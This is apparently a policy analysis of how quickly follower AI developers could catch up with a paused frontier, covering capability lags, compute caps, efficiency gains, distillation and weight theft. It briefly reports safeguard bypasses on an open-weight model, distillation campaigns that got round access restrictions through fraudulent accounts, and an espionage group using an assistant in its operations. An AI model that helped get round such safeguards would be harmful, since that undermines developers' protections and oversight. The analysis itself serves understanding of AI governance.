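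The omission matters for a pause because a halt would presumably leave the leaders with every model they had already trained, including unreleased ones. Followers would have to match those models to catch up, and the public lag understates that distance. But followers have private models too. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* argues that the American and Chinese governments and their companies have little incentive to disclose progress or constraints, so the true state of the competition is rarely visible until some event exposes it. It cites DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, which showed that the gap was much narrower than it had appeared.

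### The lag in cyber capability

Cyber skills get the closest attention because attackers can use an open-weight model without the developer's monitoring, so the lag is also the time defenders have to prepare. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of the ECI and puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leaders in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

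Anthropic's researchers estimated a slightly shorter lag by measuring when a follower first acquired a particular ability. Mythos Preview was, according to the company, the first model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in open weights being seen as dangerous, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. The two estimates also measure different things, since GLM-5.3 can build such exploits but still scores 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index.

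AISI's latest test gives a similar lag. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) compared the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi K3.1 Pro from October, with weights in November, so the lag is about four or five months. That is at least twice Raschka's figure of 64 days for the same Kimi model on general benchmarks.

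According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A cyber test of the released model may therefore overstate how far behind Moonshot's know-how is. AISI also thinks its July tests slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it did not try special methods to get the best performance out of them.

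### The lag since 2023

Older measurements don't describe the current gap, but they show whether followers have been gaining. SemiAnalysis calls Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. It uses different benchmarks for each period, since a test that separated models well in 2023 may be too easy to do so now.

A single release can apparently change the lag by months. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that DeepSeek V3, released that December, only matched Claude 3 Opus, a model 9.8 months older, which is the widest gap it records. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and Raschka puts it 130 days behind. The V3 and R1 figures come from different indices, so the size of the drop is approximate, but *How far behind are open models?*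 also finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

The average lag has changed little over longer periods. Epoch AI estimated that it was three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and later found a lag of four months for early 2026. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models. In cyber capabilities, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and in December it wrote that the gap had "broadly held".

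The gap appears to have closed quickly if measured from DeepSeek V3, but not if measured from Llama 3.1 or R1. The evidence of narrowing is strongest in cyber, while Epoch's general index gives slight evidence that the gap widened. Over the whole period, followers have roughly kept pace with fast-improving leaders.

### Why a lag is not a catch-up time

All the lags above are what *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls backward-looking gaps. Catch-up time is a forward-looking gap, so any estimate of it is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

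A follower's current lag equals the time it would need to catch up with a paused frontier if it makes the same gains as fast as the leader did. On Epoch's scores, open-weight models rose from 146.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025) to 151.6 (Kimi K2.6, April 2026), or about 1.1 points a month. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, three days after Kimi K2.6. If the frontier had stopped there, open-weight developers improving at that pace would have needed about six more months to catch up. That is close to Kimi K2.6's lag of five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score higher. Both estimates are rough, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

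If the leaders speed up shortly before they stop, followers have a larger capability gap to close than the lag suggests. Leaders may be speeding up now. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

Followers could also progress at a different pace once the leaders stopped, especially if they had been relying on the leaders' outputs. In July AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the later Mythos 5, but Moonshot caught up while the leaders were still releasing stronger models.

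## How fast better methods let developers under a compute cap approach the frontier

A follower that has reached a compute cap can catch up only through better methods and data. The time it needs to match a leader that has stopped training depends on how far the cap is below the compute used in the leader's last training run, and on how quickly training efficiency grows.

### Catch-up time under a fixed cap

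Suppose the leader used $C_{\text{leader}}$ FLOP to train its last model, and nobody else may use more than $C_{\text{cap}}$ for one model. Let $E$ be the factor by which training efficiency grows each year. If $E$ is 3, a run of fixed size achieves next year what would take three times the compute with this year's methods. After $t$ years, a run at the cap is worth $C_{\text{cap}}E^t$ FLOP in the methods of the day the leader stopped. The follower draws level when this equals $C_{\text{leader}}$, which happens at

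$$t = \frac{\ln(C_{\text{leader}}/C_{\text{cap}})}{\ln E}.$$

If the leader stops at $10^{27}$ FLOP and the cap is $10^{25}$, the follower has to make up a factor of 100. That takes 4.2 years if $E$ is 3, 2 years if it is 10, and 11.4 years if it is 1.5. A stop at $10^{27}$ FLOP is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs had probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP and that their compute was growing about fivefold a year.

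A follower at the cap would close little of this gap during a six-month pause. It needs to become 100 times as efficient, but in that time it would become 1.7 times as efficient if $E$ is 3, or 3.2 times if $E$ is 10.

The formula assumes that the follower starts with the leader's methods and data. If the follower's methods are a third as efficient, it needs another year at $E = 3$. The formula also assumes that the follower already trains at the cap, that $E$ is constant and the same for small and large runs, and that only compute and efficiency affect capability. It leaves out the months a training run takes.

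These times are much longer than the measured lags of two to ten months, even though followers already train with less compute than leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train R1 and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1, which R1 nearly matched. The measured lags are shorter because followers have also been adding compute, almost as fast as the leaders. If a follower's training compute grows fivefold a year and its methods improve threefold a year, it makes up a tenfold deficit in about 10 months. If a cap stopped the growth in compute, making up the same deficit would take 2.1 years.

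### Why efficiency does not normally close the gap

Better methods usually help leaders as well. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance as its cost falls. For example, training a program to classify ImageNet images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers can train a better model on the same budget. Leaders have the largest budgets, so they reach new capabilities first and stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

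During a pause, followers still benefit from the access effect, but leaders no longer benefit from the performance effect. Suppose the leader has 100 times the follower's training compute and $E$ is 3. If both apply better methods at full scale, the leader's advantage stays 100-fold. If the leader has stopped, its advantage falls to 33-fold after one year, 11-fold after two and 3.7-fold after three. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar process in tasks where performance has a natural ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. Leaders near such a ceiling gain little from further efficiency, so smaller developers catch up.

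Because a pause, unlike a natural ceiling, can end, a leader that kept studying methods on small models could apply what it had learned to its first large run afterwards. After 4.2 years at $E = 3$, another run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would match a $10^{29}$ FLOP run using the old methods, and the leader would again be a hundredfold ahead of anyone still at $10^{25}$ FLOP. The loss of the lead is therefore partly temporary, provided the leader keeps its advantage in chips and the rules allow small-scale research.

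### Estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers estimate $E$ by using models' release dates, capability scores and training compute to work out how fast the compute needed for a given score has fallen. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. That makes $E$ about 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

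Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the statistical scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They wrote a model's capability $S$ as

$$S = k \ln F + b,$$

where $F$ is its training compute, $k$ is the gain from more compute, and $b$ is the quality of its methods and data. To estimate $k$, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta trained each generation with a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

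$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The three generations give different values of $k$, so the estimates of $E$ range from 1 to 50. In the same data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods at fixed compute would have supplied about 0.3 units of that. A follower held at a compute cap would therefore advance at a little over half the leaders' former speed.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looked only at catch-up. For each of several capability levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold on a weighted average. For example, a Qwen3 model from Alibaba outperformed a Qwen2.5 model released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the rates for individual levels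 ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that a few unusual models have a large influence. Newer models may also owe part of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter piece that gives its author's own view, estimates about 10 when all stages of training are included. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates to get about 2.5, with half the weight on how fast the computation needed to run a model at a given level has fallen.

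| Estimate | $E$ (range) | Years to make up a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 (2 to 6) | 4.2 (2.6 to 6.6) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1 to 50) | 2.6 (1.2 to never) |
| Scher | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.5 (0.9 to 6.6) |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.6) |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 5.0 (2.3 to 11) |

The higher figures come from studies that include post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Scher also counts distilled models. Including them is appropriate for measuring catch-up as it happens now, but part of that catch-up may depend on leaders continuing to release better models.

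### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates come from years in which developers were also using more compute. This matters because some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without certain improvements. They compared the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM architecture, and also removed later refinements to the Transformer. At small scale, all the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

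The Transformer's advantage then grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. By extrapolation, it reached several hundredfold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly the budget of a notable model in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data produced another gain that depends on scale. Together these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues put the total below 100-fold, even after adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes they could not test.

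Much of the measured $E$ may therefore come from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, and a cap would end those gains. In the example, a rate of 2.1 gives a catch-up time of 6.2 years. If the follower gained only as much as small models did, it would need more than 11 years. Tadepalli also isolates the part of the gain that does not depend on scale, which is about 2.6-fold over the whole period. At that rate, the follower would need about 50 years.

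Fifty years is too pessimistic for a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP. A run of that size is several hundred times larger than the 2023 budget, so the follower already benefits greatly from the Transformer and similar methods, but it loses the gain from scaling up further. A new method could still help it a great deal, though one whose benefit grows with compute would help it less than it would help a leader at $10^{27}$. Under a much lower cap, new methods of this kind might hardly help at all.

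The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year as developers scale them up, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. For a pause, the relevant baseline is the leader's last model, and a high rate of progress since 2012 doesn't guarantee any particular rate from that starting point.

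There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the conclusions about large models extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not vary the training data, and better data may account for most recent gains. Capabilities continued to improve in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if efficiency gains came only from scaling. The 2024 study found that changes in methods had a negligible effect on how performance scales with compute, although its observational data were less suited to detecting such an effect.

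Even if past gains did depend on scale, future ones might not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a cap, they would have reason to look for methods that work within it. The same paper gives an extreme model in which capability equals

$$\min(A,T)\cdot T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms then stop helping once $A$ exceeds $T$, and a follower at a cap would eventually stop improving altogether. Reality is probably well short of that extreme. For a follower at $10^{25}$ FLOP, values of $E$ between 2 and 10 all seem plausible, which means about two to seven years to make up a factor of 100.

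### Post-training, longer reasoning and AI researchers

A single discovery could shorten the catch-up time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models such as R1 was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If another discovery of that size were made during a pause and worked under the cap, the remaining factor would fall from 100 to 10. At $E = 3$, the catch-up time would halve from 4.2 years to 2.1. Reasoning would no longer help followers catch up, since the leaders' models already have it.

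A cap on training also leaves developers free to use more inference compute, the computation a model performs when it runs. Tadepalli cites a rule of thumb that 10 times more inference compute can substitute for 10 to 100 times more training compute. If this holds over such a wide range, a follower could make up for a training run 100 times smaller by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute on each task. That might be feasible for a few valuable tasks, such as finding a vulnerability in widely used software, but not for serving millions of customers. The leaders could also run their existing models for longer, and they have more chips to run them on.

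AI-assisted research could raise $E$. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year at first, but AI models help researchers enough to double the pace of improvement every year. The catch-up time in the example then falls from 4.2 years to about 2.0. Tadepalli asked whether recursive self-improvement could sustain itself without more chips or human researchers. In the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep the process going. Self-improvement sustained itself in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli says this share should not be read as a probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

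This may overstate what a capped follower could do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that estimates of the returns to software research come from a period when compute grew rapidly, so they may credit researchers with gains that came from larger runs. A follower would also have weaker models to do its research and fewer chips to run them on. But if the leaders let customers use their best existing models, followers could use those for research too.

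### How much the remaining gap matters

A follower might become a serious rival, or a serious danger, before it draws level. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns to compute will make cheap models nearly as good as expensive ones, even if the leaders never stop. They use a standard relation between training compute $C$ and loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

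$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7.$$

This gives a loss of about 1.84 at $10^{25}$ FLOP and about 1.77 at $10^{27}$, so a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 4 percent. In their model, one developer spends the same amount on training every year while another increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, and both benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods. The difference in loss between them grows for about three years and then shrinks towards zero. A developer under a compute cap would approach the frontier more slowly than the one with constant spending, because a cap counted in FLOP prevents it from using cheaper hardware to train larger models.

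Small differences in loss can still matter. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which all three *Meek Models* authors co-wrote, shows that convergence depends on how one measures capability. Any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark score, must eventually converge. On many measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, a leader that keeps scaling up stays ahead. The paper estimates that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would then make roughly twice as many errors. That hardly matters in a short task that someone checks, but it could determine whether the model succeeds at a long task in which any mistake causes failure.

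If the leaders stop, the gap closes even on the unlimited measures, because the follower is approaching a fixed level. The formula gives the time to reach that level in full. For skills where a slightly worse model is good enough, such as writing routine code or perhaps some kinds of cyberattack, the gap could stop mattering a year or more earlier. At $E = 3$, a follower that needed only to come within a factor of 5 of the leader's compute would get there in 2.7 years instead of 4.2.

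### Whether a cap would slow the research itself

Developers need compute to discover better methods as well as to use them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into the original experiments behind 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The paper that introduced the Transformer used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible amount, often because they did the same calculation faster. If regulators had limited each project to the compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips, researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations.

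As a rough illustration, if losing half the innovations halved the pace of progress, catch-up time would double, from 4.2 years to 8.4 at $E = 3$. The actual effect could be smaller, because researchers short of compute would design experiments that need less of it. It could also be larger, because Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at scale. The sample also contains no innovations that closed developers kept secret.

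Large experiments matter most if the benefits of new methods depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues note that such a method may look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers could miss its value without a large one. In the baseline model of Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), researchers can readily substitute thinking for compute. When Whitfill and Wu instead assumed that progress requires experiments near the size of frontier models, extra researchers were of almost no use without extra compute.

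A cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP per model would allow most experiments of the kind Barnett studied. The compute used to develop new innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 2028, still a tenth of the cap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress, because some advances work at any scale. To slow efficiency research much, a cap would have to limit a developer's total research compute or be set far below $10^{25}$ FLOP. Otherwise a fixed cap becomes less restrictive every year, which is why *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would need to lower it as methods improve.

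## How much followers depend on a leader that keeps moving

Estimates of training efficiency combine what followers invent with what they take from leaders. A halt would cut off some of what they take but would not stop them from inventing. According to Epoch AI, laboratories with little compute can gain on the leaders in three ways: by improving algorithms and data themselves, by replicating the leaders' innovations, or by using the leaders' models, mainly to produce training data. Replication and borrowed data mainly help a follower catch up. To pass the leader, it needs an improvement of its own, though a small one is enough once it has caught up.

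Epoch doubts that these routes together make up for a tenfold compute deficit, partly because leaders benefit from new methods too. That reason no longer holds once the leaders pause.

### Followers' own methods

A shortage of chips gives followers a reason to try risky ideas that save compute. Chan (2026) gives several Chinese examples in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee. DeepSeek developed a form of sparse attention, which cuts the computation and memory a model needs to relate the parts of a text to one another. Zhipu has since adopted it. Moonshot designed a hybrid attention mechanism that handles a million tokens much more efficiently. Epoch adds DeepSeek's GRPO, a training method that scores each of a model's answers against its other answers to the same question.

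There is less evidence that leaders have adopted such methods. mtslive writes that several techniques pioneered in China have become central to model architecture in American laboratories, but does not name them. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because, as Chan notes, American companies now share less of their research.

Epoch doesn't expect followers to innovate faster than the leaders. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, and leaders can run more of them. Leaders also pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, the scaling laws that guide their training, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. This record makes it unlikely that followers would overtake a leader that was still advancing, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could catch up with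 one that had stopped.

### How distillation works and where it stops

In the original form of distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. If $p(y)$ is the teacher's probability for token $y$ and $q(y)$ is the student's, training minimises

$$-\sum_y p(y)\,\ln q(y),$$

which is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. A competitor usually sees only the teacher's finished answers, so it collects many of them and trains its own model to predict them. Either way, a perfect student would behave exactly like the teacher and make the same mistakes.

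In practice, distilled models usually fall short of the model they learn from, especially when they are small. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several Qwen models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. The gaps were smaller on the mathematics test MATH, where the same three models scored 97.3, 94.3 and 83.9 percent. Epoch warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general.

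A follower can train a model that beats its teacher on some tasks by using only the teacher's correct answers. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of programming problem 60 percent of the time. A student that imitates everything the teacher writes should reach 60 percent at best, but if the follower runs the programs and trains it only on those that work, the student could do better. But the follower gets no working programs to train on for problems that the teacher never solves.

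To go much further, a follower needs reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. Epoch, citing Lambert, thinks followers still have to do this training themselves to get models that reason well across many settings. It guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute deficit severalfold but does not close it. The evidence is patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of several steps in its training, so it contributed at most a sixfold reduction.

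### What companies and officials have documented

OpenAI began warning about large-scale distillation by competitors in early 2025. In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

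Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports larger numbers. It attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
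| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so ranking the companies by total is misleading. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily average of about 860,000 exchanges is roughly half of Alibaba's 1.6 million.

These quantities are large compared with what distillation needs. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models using about 4 billion tokens of R1's answers. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. On the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 trillion tokens, though nobody outside the company knows how many of the exchanges it used for training.

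Some of the activity went beyond copying answers. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that Zhipu had used it to write training tasks and filter data. Alibaba used Claude to advance its research on model architecture, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Claude's ability limits a model that only imitates it, but that limit does not apply to research done with Claude's help, so these uses could help a follower overtake as well as catch up.

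In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a stronger claim in a joint advisory. They named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could only have used GPT-5 for later versions, so the list is not good evidence about how the company made its breakthrough in January 2025.

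### How much distillation explains

The accused companies and the Chinese government dispute both the facts and the motives. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called such allegations groundless. It also quotes Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, who says distillation is common throughout the industry and Chinese companies obtain their data lawfully. The article notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors over its own use of books as training data. The settlement may show hypocrisy, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

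The sharpest dispute is over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, as Chow reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports a reply by Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so training a new frontier model in the two weeks between would have been a world record.

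Xia's timeline is less decisive than it looks. Uren reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) that on 30 June Anthropic announced that the US government had lifted export controls on Fable 5 and that customers would regain access, so some customers must have had the model earlier. A developer can also add distilled data late in training, which takes far less time than building a model from scratch. But Anthropic's September account of Moonshot mainly describes requests to its Opus models, not to Fable. Shen reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) that other researchers said the accusers had shown no evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

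The accusers have a commercial and political interest in the outcome. Chinese developers undercut American companies on price, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asks Congress for tighter chip controls and a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal. If Chinese progress depends on copying, that progress is not evidence that the chip controls have failed. SCSP, a policy group that itself wants to protect the American lead, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the companies' counts. It adds that benchmark data alone cannot separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation.

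The boldest estimate of the effect comes from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying that the American lead is six to nine months and could have been a year to 18 months without distillation, which would mean that distillation halves the lead. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. The two views are compatible, since Chinese developers could be capable inventors and still be twice as far behind without the leading models' outputs. It seems well supported that distillation happens on a large scale, but the size of its effect is mostly guesswork.

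### Papers, people and theft

A follower can also copy a method without using the leader's model, sometimes with very little information. In 2021 a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the broad outline of its design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2 percent. Several laboratories also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the method. Much of the help comes from knowing that something is possible, because this tells other laboratories where to put their effort.

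Copying still takes time and money. Even a follower that immediately understood a new method would need perhaps three months for a training run. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy working training methods from others.

Staff who change jobs also carry methods between companies, in both directions. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French developer with less compute, while leaders recruit from universities and smaller companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Leaders can also read the technical reports that open-weight developers publish. Because leaders publish less themselves, this exchange of methods may now favour them.

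Stealing the weights would be faster than any of this, because it would give a follower the leader's model itself. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways of attacking a developer to obtain its weights. It also defined five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. AI models have since taken over much of an attacker's work. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude at every stage of its operations and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Anthropic also found lone criminals running campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

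That suggests more groups could attempt to steal a frontier model now than in 2024, although it was not itself such a theft. Defenders have the same tools. With Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The documented campaigns against Claude took its outputs, not its weights, perhaps because outputs are much easier to get.

A pause would make stolen weights more valuable. They fall behind the frontier within months when leading developers keep advancing, but they would stay at the frontier throughout a pause. A thief that ignored the pause could also continue training them.

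### What a halted leader would still supply

If a leader stopped developing new models but kept selling its existing ones, followers could continue to copy them. Uren describes a grey market in which intermediaries create accounts under false identities and sell access to Claude in China at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Some also sell logs of their customers' exchanges to model developers. Uren expects American enforcement to have little effect because the trade is so profitable. Logs already in circulation would remain available even if the leader withdrew the model.

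A leader can protect its best models by keeping them from the general public. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected customers. Safeguards alone may only divert distillation to other models. When Anthropic's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempts to extract Fable's cyber skills, Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Leaders that paused together would therefore need similar protections, and each would give up revenue by restricting its best model.

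A halted leader would stop supplying followers with better teacher models. Followers value these highly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Followers would also lose evidence that further abilities are achievable, along with the methods that leaders discover in their largest runs. They would probably still approach the leader's last public model quickly, then slow down as they ran out of things to copy. The leader's unreleased models would be harder to match, and going beyond them would take original work. The simple formula for catch-up, which assumes that followers move at a constant speed, is therefore too pessimistic for a leader mainly worried about being overtaken.

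mtslive speculates that, because of this dependence, restraint by the American laboratories alone might be enough to slow both countries, with no treaty. The piece adds that laboratories could delay the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal work as much, which would preserve their lead. Such a policy would deny followers a better teacher, but it would not be a frontier pause, because the leaders would still be training more capable models in private.

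## Projections of what happens when leaders stop or slow

Leading developers have never halted while followers kept training, so every estimate of the effects is a judgement or the output of a simulation. Most of the estimates here come from two research groups, the AI Futures Project and Forethought. Both argue that the United States could slow down for a while without losing to China, but whether they are right depends on a few assumptions.

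### A year to close a gap of six months

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives the most direct estimate. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

The post doesn't show a calculation, but the formula for catch-up time reproduces the figure. If a follower six months behind moves at half speed without new American models and methods to copy, it needs

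$$\frac{6}{0.5 - 0} = 12\ \text{months}.$$

By the same reasoning, a lead of four to eight months would take eight to 16 months to close. The doubling comes entirely from the assumption that the follower's speed halves. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic implied the same factor when he said that distillation had halved the American lead, but that was also a judgement. If Chinese developers kept their full speed, the estimated catch-up time would fall from a year to six months, and if they stole the best American weights, they would not need to catch up at all. The estimate also assumes that they keep adding chips. A compute cap that applied to them too would lengthen the catch-up time, possibly to several years.

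Under the same assumption, a leader keeps its lead much longer by slowing down than by halting. Suppose half of the follower's speed is independent of the leader and half depends on the leader's speed. If the leader moves at a fraction $r$ of its full speed, the follower moves at $(1+r)/2$, and the gap closes at a rate of $(1-r)/2$. A six-month gap then lasts 12 months if the leader halts, 24 months if it goes at half speed, and ten years if it goes at nine-tenths speed.

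A follower might also start fast and slow down later, since it would first copy what the leader had already released. If it covered the first four months of the six-month gap at full speed and the last two at quarter speed, it would still take a year to catch up, the same as at a steady half speed. But after six months the leader would be 1.5 months ahead instead of three.

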